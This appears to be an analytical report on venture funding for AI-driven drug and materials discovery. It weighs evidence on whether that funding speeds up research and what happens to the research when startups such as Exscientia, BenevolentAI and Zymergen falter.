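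In Hao and colleagues' career data, by contrast, young natural scientists who used AI were less likely to leave academic research than those who did not. But the study counted people as having left when they stopped publishing, so it would miss a biologist who joined a startup and kept writing papers.

Several startups came out of universities. Accipiter Bio grew out of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, and MIT researchers founded Boltz to develop the open models they had built there. Boltz raised $28 million in January 2026 and will use Pfizer's historical data in its models. Its founders still work on the same scientific problem and offer open models, but they now have access to data that few universities could get and a customer whose needs they have to consider.

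Many of the best-known founders came from other companies. Periodic's founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Warp Sciences' founder came from OpenAI. If venture funding draws such people from general AI into chemistry, the natural sciences gain researchers without universities losing any. But the startups also need chemists and biologists, many of whom come from universities.

### New research or redirected research?

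A startup that plans to hire 100 scientists may add fewer than 100 people to research, because some will come from laboratories that can't replace them all. Suppose 40 of the hires would otherwise have left science and 60 come from other laboratories, which manage to replace only 20 of them. If those 20 replacements would also have left science, the total number of researchers rises by 60, and the other 40 jobs have only moved from one topic to another. In fields where trained people are scarce, more of the hiring will move jobs between topics in this way.

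The AlphaFold results are similarly ambiguous. Research on newly predicted proteins grew relative to research on other proteins, but this could be because scientists dropped older projects, started additional ones, or both.

Some venture-funded work probably would not have happened otherwise. Leash's billions of binding measurements and Tahoe's 100 million cells required large, repetitive experiments that would have been hard to fund with an ordinary university grant. Kortum and Lerner's estimate also suggests that venture capital adds inventions overall. But CuspAI's move into chip materials redirected an existing team. Many startups working on familiar cancer targets may also be repeating work that drug companies would have done anyway.

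Whether redirection does harm depends on what the scientists would have done instead. A tenth team working on IL-17 adds little, so more is lost if its members would otherwise have studied tuberculosis than if they would have been the eleventh team working on PD-L1. Public datasets could draw some researchers back to neglected problems, as AlphaFold's free predictions did for neglected proteins. But a dataset can't create a paying market for an antibiotic, so later development would still need grants, guaranteed purchases or other funding that doesn't require a quick return.

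## Has the money made research faster?

AI has probably made designing a promising molecule faster and cheaper, but there is little sign so far that it leads to more drugs or materials that work. Clinical trials take years, and most of the results available in 2026 come from programs that began before the funding boom.

"Faster" can mean three different things:

- **More candidates per dollar:** a laboratory confirms more promising molecules or materials for the same money.
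- **Less time to a tested candidate:** a team gets from an idea to something worth testing in patients or in a product sooner.
- **More products that work:** more drugs pass their trials, or more materials reach customers.

### More candidates per dollar

A simple formula gives the number of candidates that a laboratory can confirm:

confirmed candidates = designs tested × hit rate

The formula does not include the number of designs the model proposes. Proposing a million molecules instead of a thousand helps only if the best of the million are more likely to work. Stanford HAI describes the gap between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test as a recurring theme across the sciences, and says that few AI discoveries have still been confirmed by experiment.

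In protein design, hit rates have risen a great deal. Chai Discovery reported that 16% of the antibodies its Chai-2 model designed from scratch bound to their targets, which it called 100-fold better than earlier computational methods, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Its newer model, Chai-3, reportedly doubles the success rate, which Dotson takes to mean about 35% to 40%. If each test costs $70, roughly what Horsman's estimate for Anthropic's protein campaign implies, the testing cost per binder is:

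| Hit rate | Designs tested per binder | Testing cost per binder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 625 | $43,750 |
| 16% | about 6 | $440 |
| 38% | about 3 | $180 |

Chai chose the targets and the comparison, so the hundredfold figure may overstate its model's advantage. But Anthropic's 27% hit rate with publicly available models suggests that binders have become much cheaper to find. The later rise in hit rate from 16% to 38% matters less, because it saves $260 per binder, which is trivial next to the cost of turning one into a drug.

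For small-molecule drugs, the main evidence comes from Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to choose targets and design molecules. Insilico Medicine (2025) reports making and testing about 60 to 200 molecules per project, but gives no comparable figure for conventional projects. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* repeats an estimate that finding rentosertib, Insilico's best-known drug, cost about $150,000 out of pocket, and warns that this figure comes from the industry itself. The estimate can hardly include salaries, because employing one experienced chemist for the 18 months the work took would cost more than that.

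### Less time to a tested candidate

Between 2021 and 2024, Insilico chose 22 preclinical candidates, the molecules that a company prepares for human trials. It says that reaching this choice took 12 to 18 months on average from the start of a project, compared with 2.5 to 4 years in traditional drug discovery. By these figures, Insilico was 1.7 to 4 times as fast.

The comparison is weak because it sets one company's projects against a general range for the industry, and some of the difference could come from easier targets or more decisive managers. An average over chosen candidates also leaves out projects the company abandoned. And a company decides when a molecule is good enough to count as a candidate, so it could speed up this stage by lowering its standards and leaving more problems for later.

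*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Insilico's 2024 paper on rentosertib, reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from target discovery to a drug candidate. That claim is still believable, and the drug has since been given to patients. Outside drug development, a university team used AI and robots to improve an enzyme 11-fold in four weeks. Design itself has probably become faster, but nobody has measured by how much under equal conditions.

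A drug that is discovered quickly may still not get through development. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug that its developers dropped after its first human trial despite a favorable safety profile. Companies sometimes drop drugs for business reasons, so this doesn't prove that the molecule was bad.

### Do AI-discovered drugs pass more trials?

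Drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 checks for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 tests it in a larger group before regulators decide whether to approve it.

*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, by Meier, Markey and van Langen, presents the best-known count of AI-discovered drugs, a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group. By the end of 2023, 24 molecules had completed phase 1 and 21 of them (88%) had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. The historical rate is 40% to 65%. In phase 2, about 40% succeeded, which is close to the usual rate.

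*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body absorbs and tolerates it, and AI models may be good at designing molecules with good properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so even a well-designed molecule will fail if its designers chose the wrong target.

The choice of projects may also explain some of the advantage of AI programs in phase 1. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the argument of Bender and colleagues that most AI programs work on established biology and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

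The samples are also small. With 21 successes out of 24, the true phase 1 rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 97%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, a company that sells data on private investments, called the 40% phase 2 rate an improvement on the industry average of 29%. But PitchBook also noted that AI-focused biotechs had completed just 10 trials, which presumably means phase 2 trials. With four successes out of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so it isn't possible to tell from these trials whether AI drugs do better than average, worse or the same.

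The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials, published a newer comparison in 2026. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that over the latest three years, 75% of AI-enabled programs at small drug companies succeeded in phase 1, substantially more than at similar companies without AI. Phase 2 success was about the same in both groups, and too few drugs had completed phase 3 to compare. This is better evidence than the 2024 study because it compares companies of similar size and checks that each program used AI. But the AI companies may have picked safer projects, and the number of verified programs was small.

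AI companies' drugs succeed in phase 2 as often as other drugs, which is mildly good news. If the companies were just pushing weak drugs through phase 1, more of those drugs should fail in phase 2.

Drug development as a whole has not become faster. Roland reports that the time from the first trial to approval grew in 2025, matching its longest in the past decade. Trials took longer, partly because of slow enrollment, and companies waited longer between them. AI that designs molecules does not help with either problem.

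### Rentosertib: a promising but small trial

Rentosertib is the most complete test of AI drug discovery so far, because Insilico used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. The drug blocks TNIK, a protein involved in scarring.

In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The main purpose was to test safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in patients on the highest dose, 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 milliliters in those on the placebo.

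AJMC gives the uncertainty. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from 10.9 to 185.9 milliliters for the highest dose, and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. These ranges overlap. The difference between the groups is 118.7 milliliters, and combining the two errors gives a margin of about 130 either way:

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130

By this rough calculation, the benefit over placebo could be anywhere from −11 to 249 milliliters. The drug probably helped, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

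Other details of the trial are reasons for caution. Buntz (2025) reports in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* that only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose completed the treatment, compared with 88% on the placebo. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver problems, and four of those were also taking nintedanib, one of the two standard drugs for the disease. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, although patients on the highest dose reported that their coughing improved.

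Patients who were not taking a standard drug gained the most, 187.8 milliliters. In *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, Saintsing reports that Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who was not involved in the study, pointed out that rentosertib gave no additional benefit when combined with the standard drugs. That could hurt sales, because the standard drugs will soon get cheaper as their patents expire. Cruwys also noted that Insilico used the same kinds of data and the same animal models as the rest of the industry, whose lung fibrosis drugs have mostly failed in later trials.

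In blood tests, levels of several proteins linked to scarring fell at the highest dose of the drug, and the changes matched improvements in breathing. This suggests that TNIK may be a real target, though the researchers treated the analysis as exploratory.

The placebo result changed between reports. In April, Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported a decline of 62.3 milliliters in the placebo group, which would make the drug's advantage about 161 milliliters instead of 119. Insilico's release on the published paper mentions an analysis that excludes two patients with unreliable starting measurements, one of them on the placebo. That exclusion may explain the difference. If leaving out one or two patients can change the result this much, the trial is too small to settle the question.

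Encouraging results are also common at this stage. GRI-0621, another lung fibrosis drug, improved lung function by 99 milliliters over placebo in a 12-week trial with 35 patients, according to Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *Oral therapy GRI-0621 boosts lung function, repairs tissue in IPF*.

Insilico dosed the first patient in its phase 3 trial in September 2026. The trial will follow about 320 patients in China for a year each. The company expects results in December 2029 and hopes for approval in September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

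### REC-994: early promise that faded

Recursion's drug REC-994 is an example of a promising trend that disappeared. The company used the earliest version of its cell-analysis technology to identify the drug as a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain can bleed.

The phase 2 trial enrolled 62 patients and gave them 200 milligrams a day, 400 milligrams a day or a placebo. Recursion (2025) reported these results after 12 months:

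| | 400 mg | 200 mg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients measured | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| Average change in lesion volume | −457 mm³ | +61 mm³ | +53 mm³ |
| Share of patients whose lesions shrank | 50% | similar to placebo | 28% |

The drug met the trial's main goal, which was safety. Recursion described the lesion results as promising, but the p-value for the 400-milligram dose was 0.449. If the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 45% of the time. The company acknowledged that it had not designed the trial large enough to show a statistically significant benefit.

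Patients on the higher dose also seemed to function better in daily life after a year. But more of them had started with serious disabilities, and people who are unusually unwell when a trial begins often improve somewhat without any treatment. Several other measures reported by patients and doctors showed no difference.

Recursion kept following the patients and moved those on the placebo and the lower dose to 400 milligrams. The improvements did not last, and the patients who switched from the placebo did not improve significantly. The company ended the program in May 2025, more than three years after the first patient joined the trial, in a statement that the Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation published in *Recursion's REC-994* (2025).

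This failure is weak evidence about Recursion's current models, which are much newer than the method that found REC-994. But it shows why a result like rentosertib's needs to be tested in a longer and larger trial.

### How far the other drugs have got

Regulators had not approved any AI-discovered drug by November 2026. These are some of the best-known candidates:

| Candidate | Company | Disease | Status |
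|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Takeda | Psoriasis | US decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Insilico Medicine | Lung fibrosis | Phase 3 |
| GB-0895 | Generate Biomedicines | Severe asthma | Phase 3 |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Brain blood vessel disease | Ended after phase 2 |
| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | ALS | Failed to advance beyond an early trial |
| Undisclosed | Isomorphic Labs | Cancer and immune disease | No human trial announced |

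Zasocitinib, which may soon attract headlines as the first approved AI drug, supports the case for computer-aided chemistry more than the case for the AI models that investors have been funding since 2024. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, relied heavily on physics-based simulation of how molecules bind, along with some machine learning. Nimbus's head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use." The drug's target was also well known, and another company already had an approved drug against it. In two phase 3 trials, zasocitinib left 69% to 71% of patients with clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

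Generate says it used AI to optimize the antibody GB-0895 to bind tightly and last long enough that patients need an injection only every six months. The company plans to enroll 786 people in each of two trials and expects results in late 2028 or early 2029. ALS, which Verge tried to treat, is a much harder problem because scientists don't understand its causes well. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, counts Verge's drug among the field's high-profile setbacks.

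Isomorphic Labs has repeatedly moved its target for a first human trial. In 2025 Demis Hassabis said the company would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. In January 2026 he expected the first trials by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). In May he told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" about the 2025 date and had meant preclinical work, Quartz (2026) reports. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a July 2025 interview, reported by Clinical Trials Arena, in which Colin Murdoch, then the company's president, said it was preparing to dose its first patients.

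When Isomorphic announced its $5 billion round on November 17, it said only that positive preclinical results were "setting the stage for clinical entry," and by early December it had given no new date. Such a delay is not unusual for a drug developer about five years old, but it is awkward for one that promises to speed up drug discovery. Isomorphic has not disclosed its targets or lead diseases, according to European Biotechnology Magazine's *Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1B for AI-enabled drug discovery drive*, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose unusually hard problems.

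Chai Discovery signed deals with Eli Lilly, Pfizer and Novartis in 2026, which suggests that experienced buyers find its antibody designs useful. But neither Chai nor its partners appear to have announced a human trial of an antibody that Chai's models designed.

### Why faster discovery saves less time than it seems to

Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take six. If AI makes discovery *s* times as fast, the total time in years is:

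total = 4/s + 6

| Speed of discovery | Discovery | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 2.6 times as fast | 1.5 years | 6 years | 7.5 years |
| 10 times as fast | 0.4 years | 6 years | 6.4 years |
| Instant | 0 years | 6 years | 6 years |

Making discovery ten times as fast cuts the total by only 36%, and no improvement in discovery can bring the total below six years. The second row uses the midpoints of Insilico's ranges and generously assumes that the same speedup applies to all four years. By one estimate, the three phases of trials for cancer drugs take an average of 10.8 years. If discovery takes four years before that, making it ten times as fast would cut the total from 14.8 years to 11.2, or by 24%.

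Rentosertib follows this pattern. Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so approval in September 2030 would come almost 11 years later. If finding a candidate had taken 2.5 to 4 years instead of 18 months, the process would have taken 1 to 2.5 years longer. By the company's own comparison, AI therefore saved about 9% to 19% of that longer total. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that once the company has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Fifteen months passed between the publication of the phase 2a results and the first phase 3 dose, nearly as long as the 18-month search for a candidate.

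Higher success rates could make more difference. The US Food and Drug Administration says that about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25% to 30% from phase 3. With 27.5% for phase 3, every 100 drugs that enter trials would produce the following results:

| Scenario | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Drugs that pass phase 3, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's figures | 70% | 33% | 6.4 |
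| IQVIA's phase 1 rate for AI programs | 75% | 33% | 6.8 |
| Rates from the 2024 study | 88% | 40% | 9.7 |
| Twice the usual phase 2 success | 70% | 66% | 12.7 |

Success in phase 3 may be higher than the FDA's figure, but that would raise every row by the same proportion. The 2024 study's rates would produce about 50% more successful drugs than usual. More than a third of that gain depends on treating its 40% success rate in phase 2 as an improvement, which 10 trials are too few to establish. According to ProMarket, the study also had to assume ordinary success in phase 3 because the AI drugs had no record there.

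Doubling the phase 2 success rate would double the number of drugs from the same 100 candidates, though the company would have to pay for twice as many phase 3 trials. Faster discovery could also double the number of drugs, but only if the company put 200 candidates into trials and paid for twice as many trials at every phase. To raise phase 2 success, AI would have to get better at choosing targets or the patients most likely to benefit. IQVIA found that AI programs more often designed molecules against known targets.

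Speed is still valuable to investors. At the 20% yearly return a venture firm might require, a payoff that arrives 3.6 years earlier is worth almost twice as much today. Venture firms can therefore have good reason to fund faster discovery even if it does not produce more drugs that work.

### Materials: few products to judge

No one needs to run a clinical trial on a battery material, so a materials startup might be expected to reach customers sooner than a drug company. So far, Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and CuspAI do not appear to have announced a material on sale that their AI discovered. The closest cases are:

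- **Lila's catalysts:** Lila's AI agents found catalysts for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen that outperform the precious metals now in use, chief executive Geoffrey von Maltzahn told Lazarus (2026), in *AI drug discovery leaders warn U.S. health funding cuts risk falling behind*. He called them the best on record and said that a third of the suggestions had made no sense to his scientists at first. Lazarus reports no measurements or customer.
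- **CuspAI's water filters:** Kemira's planned test of 20 CuspAI structures is the nearest to a customer test, but it is still an early step. CuspAI's carbon capture candidates did not get that far.

Periodic's sales to semiconductor firms don't count here, because it sells them models and not materials.

Lila's claim would be important if true. But a catalyst that performs well in a short test also has to last thousands of hours in use, and a factory has to be able to make it cheaply and consistently. An industrial buyer will want evidence of all this before replacing a metal that already works.

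It is too early to call the lack of products a failure. When the US government started its Materials Genome Initiative in 2011, it said new materials usually took about 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use. Lithium cobalt oxide, for example, became known as a battery material in 1980, and Sony began selling batteries that used it in 1991. Lila started in 2023 and Periodic in 2025, so a product from either company in 2026 would have been far faster than usual.

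The formula for drugs also applies to materials. If finding a compound takes 3 years out of 15, finding it ten times as fast shortens the total to 12.3 years. A startup could save more time by learning early which compounds a factory can make. This is one reason to build a laboratory as well as a model.

### The paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which for a few months seemed to provide strong evidence that AI speeds up materials research. The paper described an experiment at a large, unnamed American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists, with teams receiving it at different, randomly chosen times.

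The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little, supposedly because they were worse at judging which of the AI's suggestions to test. According to the paper, 82% of the scientists had become less satisfied with their work.

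The design seemed to answer the question that the companies' own claims leave open, because random timing would separate the effect of the tool from the quality of the teams, and the paper followed ideas from discovery to prototypes. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and newspapers covered it widely.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts with Acemoglu and Autor about whether the tool and the experiment had existed as described. They could not resolve the doubts and took them to MIT, which reviewed the matter confidentially. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public archive that hosted it. It also said Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. MIT did not publish its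 findings, citing student privacy, so the public does not know exactly what was wrong with the data.

Therefore, neither the paper's figures nor their withdrawal is evidence of whether AI speeds up materials research. The 44% figure spread widely before the withdrawal, and anyone who still cites it is relying on data that the author's university does not trust.

### What sound evidence would need

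In the simplest good experiment, a drug company with, say, 40 new targets would give half of them, chosen at random, to teams with an AI system and the other half to teams without one, with the same budget and deadline for both groups. The company would decide in advance what counts as a candidate, have an independent laboratory test the results, and report every project, including those it abandoned. Outside researchers would also need access to the records. Such access might have exposed the problems in the MIT paper much sooner.

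An experiment like that would measure the effect of AI, not the effect of venture funding. Companies that raise large rounds may have had better scientists and ideas to begin with, so their success would not prove that the money caused it. Funding rounds of $300 million can't be assigned at random, but a government could assign computing time that way. If twice as many qualified startups applied to use a national supercomputer as it could serve, the government could choose among them by lottery and then compare the startups that got time with those that didn't.

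Three studies address narrower questions, but none measures whether recent venture funding brings working products to market sooner. The phytase team's test is good evidence that its model chose better mutations than a biochemist's obvious strategy would, but it covered only one enzyme. Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold found more basic research but no shift in early drug development. Kortum and Lerner linked venture capital to more patents, but their data end decades before the current boom.

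Even a fair comparison of drug success rates would need far more trials than AI companies have completed. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in phase 2 success from 33% to 50% would take about 130 drugs in each group, and detecting a doubling to 66% would take about 35 in each.

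## What happens to the research when funding falls?

When a startup runs short of money, another company often takes over its most promising projects and its software, but weaker projects stop and many staff leave. This has happened to several companies from the boom of 2020 to 2022.

### Refinancing risk

A company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, and a round can fail even if the science is going well. This danger is called refinancing risk. If a laboratory needs *n* more rounds and has the same chance *p* of raising each one, then:

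chance of finishing = p^n

A laboratory that needs four more funding rounds to finish its research, and has a 90% chance of raising each one, has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of raising all four. If the chance per round falls to 80%, the chance of raising all four falls to 41%.

The formula holds only if each round is independent of the others, but funding often falls for many companies at once. Suppose ten laboratories each have an 80% chance of raising their next round. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten fail to raise it is about one in 10 million. If all ten depend on one investor's decision, the probability is one in five.

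Refinancing risk also affects which projects begin. Suppose a first test costs $20 million and has a 25% chance of success, and that after a success another $80 million produces something worth $200 million. If the second funding round is certain, the project earns investors $10 million on average. If it has only a 60% chance, the project loses $2 million on average, so nobody pays for the test.

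Investors could instead hand over all $100 million at the start. But they would lose $50 million on average if the company spent it all regardless of the test result. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf model this trade-off mathematically in *Financing Risk and Innovation*. More cash up front protects a startup, but it reduces the value of the option to stop. That loss is greatest for the most innovative companies, because the option is worth most when the outcome is very uncertain.

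Newer data show a similar pattern. In *Financing Risk and Startup Growth*, Chen studied 148,880 US startups and used language models to search 18 million news articles for signs that funding would be scarce. Higher financing risk reduced innovation, especially the most novel kinds.

### Why startups funded in booms fail more often

*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) tracked 12,285 US startups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in a busy quarter had about a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% for those funded in a quiet one. But if they reached the stock market, the companies from busy quarters were worth about $54 million more on their first day, a large difference given that the median company was worth $151 million. They also had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often.

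Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors make riskier bets when money is plentiful. If investors had simply backed worse companies during booms, the successes should have been smaller too. The same venture firms changed the kind of company they backed, and the most experienced firms had the larger successes. Less experienced firms had more failures during booms, without clearly larger successes to offset them.

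The same pattern could also arise because exciting but risky technologies attract money. To test this, the researchers looked at money raised earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and endowments tend to invest in buyout and venture funds together, so buyout fundraising predicts venture investment but should have little to do with new inventions. The effect was even larger when measured this way, which suggests that abundant money itself encourages riskier bets. Investors can take a chance on a strange idea when they expect other investors to fund the next round.

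A wave of failures among AI-for-science startups would therefore not prove that investors had chosen badly. But the study measures bankruptcies, share values and patents, not what happened to the failed companies' research.

### Three companies from the last boom

Exscientia, BenevolentAI and Zymergen all went public in 2021 or 2022. They are well known partly because they got into trouble, so we can't infer from them how often companies from that boom failed.

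Exscientia, a British company that used AI to design drugs, merged into Recursion in November 2024. It had already cut programs and staff and lost its chief executive, according to Fierce Biotech's *After a tough year, Exscientia folds into Recursion*. Both companies' shares had fallen about 80% since their listings, according to BioSpace.

Six months after merging with Exscientia, Recursion dropped three drugs in clinical trials and one preclinical program (Recursion, 2025). All three clinical drugs were Recursion's own, including REC-994, whose early promise had faded. Recursion kept Exscientia's three wholly owned cancer programs. It paused one of them, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Recursion axes drug programmes to streamline pipeline* (2025), but later revived it, and all three were in phase 1 trials by August 2026 (Recursion, 2026).

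Recursion also kept much of Exscientia's technology. It used Exscientia's design software, Centaur, in more than ten design rounds for its existing partners and still runs an automated laboratory at Milton Park in Oxfordshire. It moved its Austrian operations, which work with patients' tissue, into a new company called Alpha Biotechnology and kept a 49% stake, according to MergerLinks' *Recursion Pharmaceuticals to spin off Alpha Biotechnology* (2025). Recursion's AI agents now use all of its data on how molecules' structures affect their activity, presumably including Exscientia's.

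The staff fared worse, with layoffs in November 2024 affecting teams from both companies. Recursion began 2025 with about 800 employees and cut a fifth of them in June, according to Fierce Biotech's *Recursion lays off 20% of staff in wake of pipeline cutbacks* (2025). The two companies spent about $606 million in cash in 2024, according to BioPharma Dive, while Recursion planned to spend less than $375 million in 2026. Some of the saving came from combining the companies and some from ending research.

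**BenevolentAI** is a London company that uses AI to find drug targets. It listed in Amsterdam in 2022 in a deal that valued it at up to €1.5 billion, according to Tech.eu's *London’s BenevolentAI lists on Euronext Amsterdam to boost drug discovery in Europe* (2022). In 2023 its leading drug failed a phase 2 trial. Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI makes deep cuts after midphase flop* reports that the company had 363 permanent employees and planned to cut up to 180 jobs and reduce its laboratory space. Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI pivots back to 'TechBio' roots, causing more layoffs* reports that in April 2024 it laid off 30% of the remaining staff, closed its US office and gave up plans to launch software products.

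Eight months later, with its founder back on the board, BenevolentAI (2024) announced that it would cut more jobs, do less early drug development and return to software products. In March 2025 it merged into an empty Luxembourg company, which took over all its assets and debts and then adopted its name. The merger removed the shares from the stock exchange, which BenevolentAI (2025) said would save money. The delisting also ended the company's duty to publish financial reports as a listed company.

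There is little public record of BenevolentAI's data, models and drug candidates since then. In June 2026 the company applied to register the name "Qor" for products including drug discovery software, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/025* (2026). So the company still exists and seems to be pursuing its software plan, but the application doesn't show whether it has a working product or customers.

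Zymergen, a California company that engineered microbes to make new materials, raised about $530 million when it went public in April 2021, according to ElevenFlo, a bankruptcy research site. It had told investors that its first product, a film for electronic displays, had a $1 billion market. Its own sales team estimated the market at $42 million to $100 million. Zymergen dropped the film in November 2021. Ginkgo Bioworks bought the company in 2022, and Zymergen filed for bankruptcy in October 2023.

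Ginkgo and Pivot Bio then bought almost all of Zymergen's assets at a two-day auction. The sales brought in $8.6 million in cash and removed more than $10 million of liabilities, according to Zymergen's *Debtors' Memorandum of Law in Support of Confirmation* (2024). The cash was less than 2% of what Zymergen had raised when it went public. Bloomberg Law's *Ginkgo Bioworks Unit Zymergen Filed for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2023) reports that Ginkgo's opening bid covered nearly all of the company's intellectual property. These records don't show how much of the data or software anyone still uses.

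Zymergen had cut 323 jobs in the 14 months before it filed for bankruptcy. About 90 employees were already working for Ginkgo under a leasing arrangement. The remaining laboratory and office equipment went to auction in January 2025.

The research may have had value despite the low price. Ginkgo already owned Zymergen and knew its assets better than any rival, which may have discouraged other bidders. A dataset or microbe that is very useful to its creators can also be worth little to a buyer who doesn't know how to use it.

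### What survives a company's failure

**Chips and standard instruments** are the easiest assets to resell because many other companies can use them, but they are usually only a small part of what investors paid for. By June 2026, Recursion had accumulated losses of $2.3 billion, while all its property and equipment had a book value of $90 million, about 4% of that. A startup that rents its computing has no chips to sell. A slump that closed many AI companies at once would also lower the price of used chips.

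Data files can survive and still be useless to a new owner who doesn't know what each experiment was meant to test, how the scientists did it and which results they distrusted. For example, Tahoe's staff might be able to explain the suspect repeat labels in Tahoe-100M, but a buyer who had only the files could not. Frozen cells and stored compounds let a new owner repeat an experiment, as long as somebody keeps paying to store them.

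**Staff** who leave take their know-how with them. Science as a whole loses little if they find similar work, especially if the team stays together, as EvolutionaryScale's did when it moved to Biohub. A team that scatters is harder to replace, because each member may know only one part of a complicated process.

Open releases are the safest, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. Scientists could keep using Tahoe-100M if Tahoe closed, whereas outsiders would have only a 27-page report if Isomorphic Labs abandoned its private drug design engine.

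Public funders could protect more of this work by requiring any company they support to deposit its data, with documentation, in a public archive if it closes. Creditors might object because exclusive data can sell for more, but Zymergen's auction suggests that they would sometimes lose very little money.

### How exposed are companies now?

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq was slightly below its November 5 level, Xinhua reported in *U.S.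 stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*.

These falls are still much smaller than the 80% that Recursion and Exscientia lost. They can reach private startups in several ways:

- Lower share prices make it less attractive to list a startup on the stock market, so venture firms have to wait longer to get their money back.
- Pension funds often limit private investments to a set share of their assets. A fund with $90 billion in listed shares and $10 billion in private companies has 10% in private companies. If the listed shares fall 12%, that rises to 11.2%, and the fund may invest less in private companies to get back to 10%.
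- Chipmakers that invest in startups may become more cautious if their own shares fall, and several of the startups share Nvidia as an investor.

Private companies are still raising money. Isomorphic announced its $5 billion round 12 days after the November 5 drop, and MegaRobo and bit.bio also raised money that month. But investors usually negotiate for weeks or months before a company announces a round, so these deals may reflect how investors felt in the summer. The large rounds that Lila and Periodic were discussing in the spring still don't appear to have closed, perhaps because investors are cautious or because the companies haven't announced them yet. Rounds in early 2027 should better show whether the drop affected private funding.

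### How long large rounds last

The largest startups may not need new money for years, which is the best argument against worrying about a fall in funding. A company's runway, the time it can keep going without new money, is roughly its cash divided by its annual spending minus income. Isomorphic doesn't disclose its spending, but even at $1 billion a year, its $7.7 billion would last more than seven years. A slump in 2027 might be over before the company needed another round.

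Companies in the last boom also looked well funded. Recursion and Exscientia had $850 million between them when they agreed to merge, but without payments from partners, that would have lasted only about 17 months at their 2024 rate of spending. Zymergen filed for bankruptcy less than two and a half years after its $530 million listing.

A listed company can fund itself for longer by selling more shares, even at a low price. Recursion's average number of shares rose from 417 million to 532 million in the year to mid-2026, which would have cut a 1% stake to about 0.78% if the investor bought no more. The company had $557 million at the end of June. In October it raised another $200 million and said its cash would last into 2029, according to The Biotech Times' *Recursion raises $200m, reports FAP and cancer trial updates* (2026). If it spent $375 million a year, the combined $757 million would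 run out around mid-2028, so Recursion is presumably counting on lower spending or payments from partners.

Most startups also need funding until their science produces something they can sell, which has usually taken 10 to 20 years for new materials. If Periodic spent $100 million a year, its $300 million seed round would last three years. If its first material took 15 years and each later round also lasted three, it would need to raise money four more times. Selling models to semiconductor firms or raising a larger next round could reduce that number.
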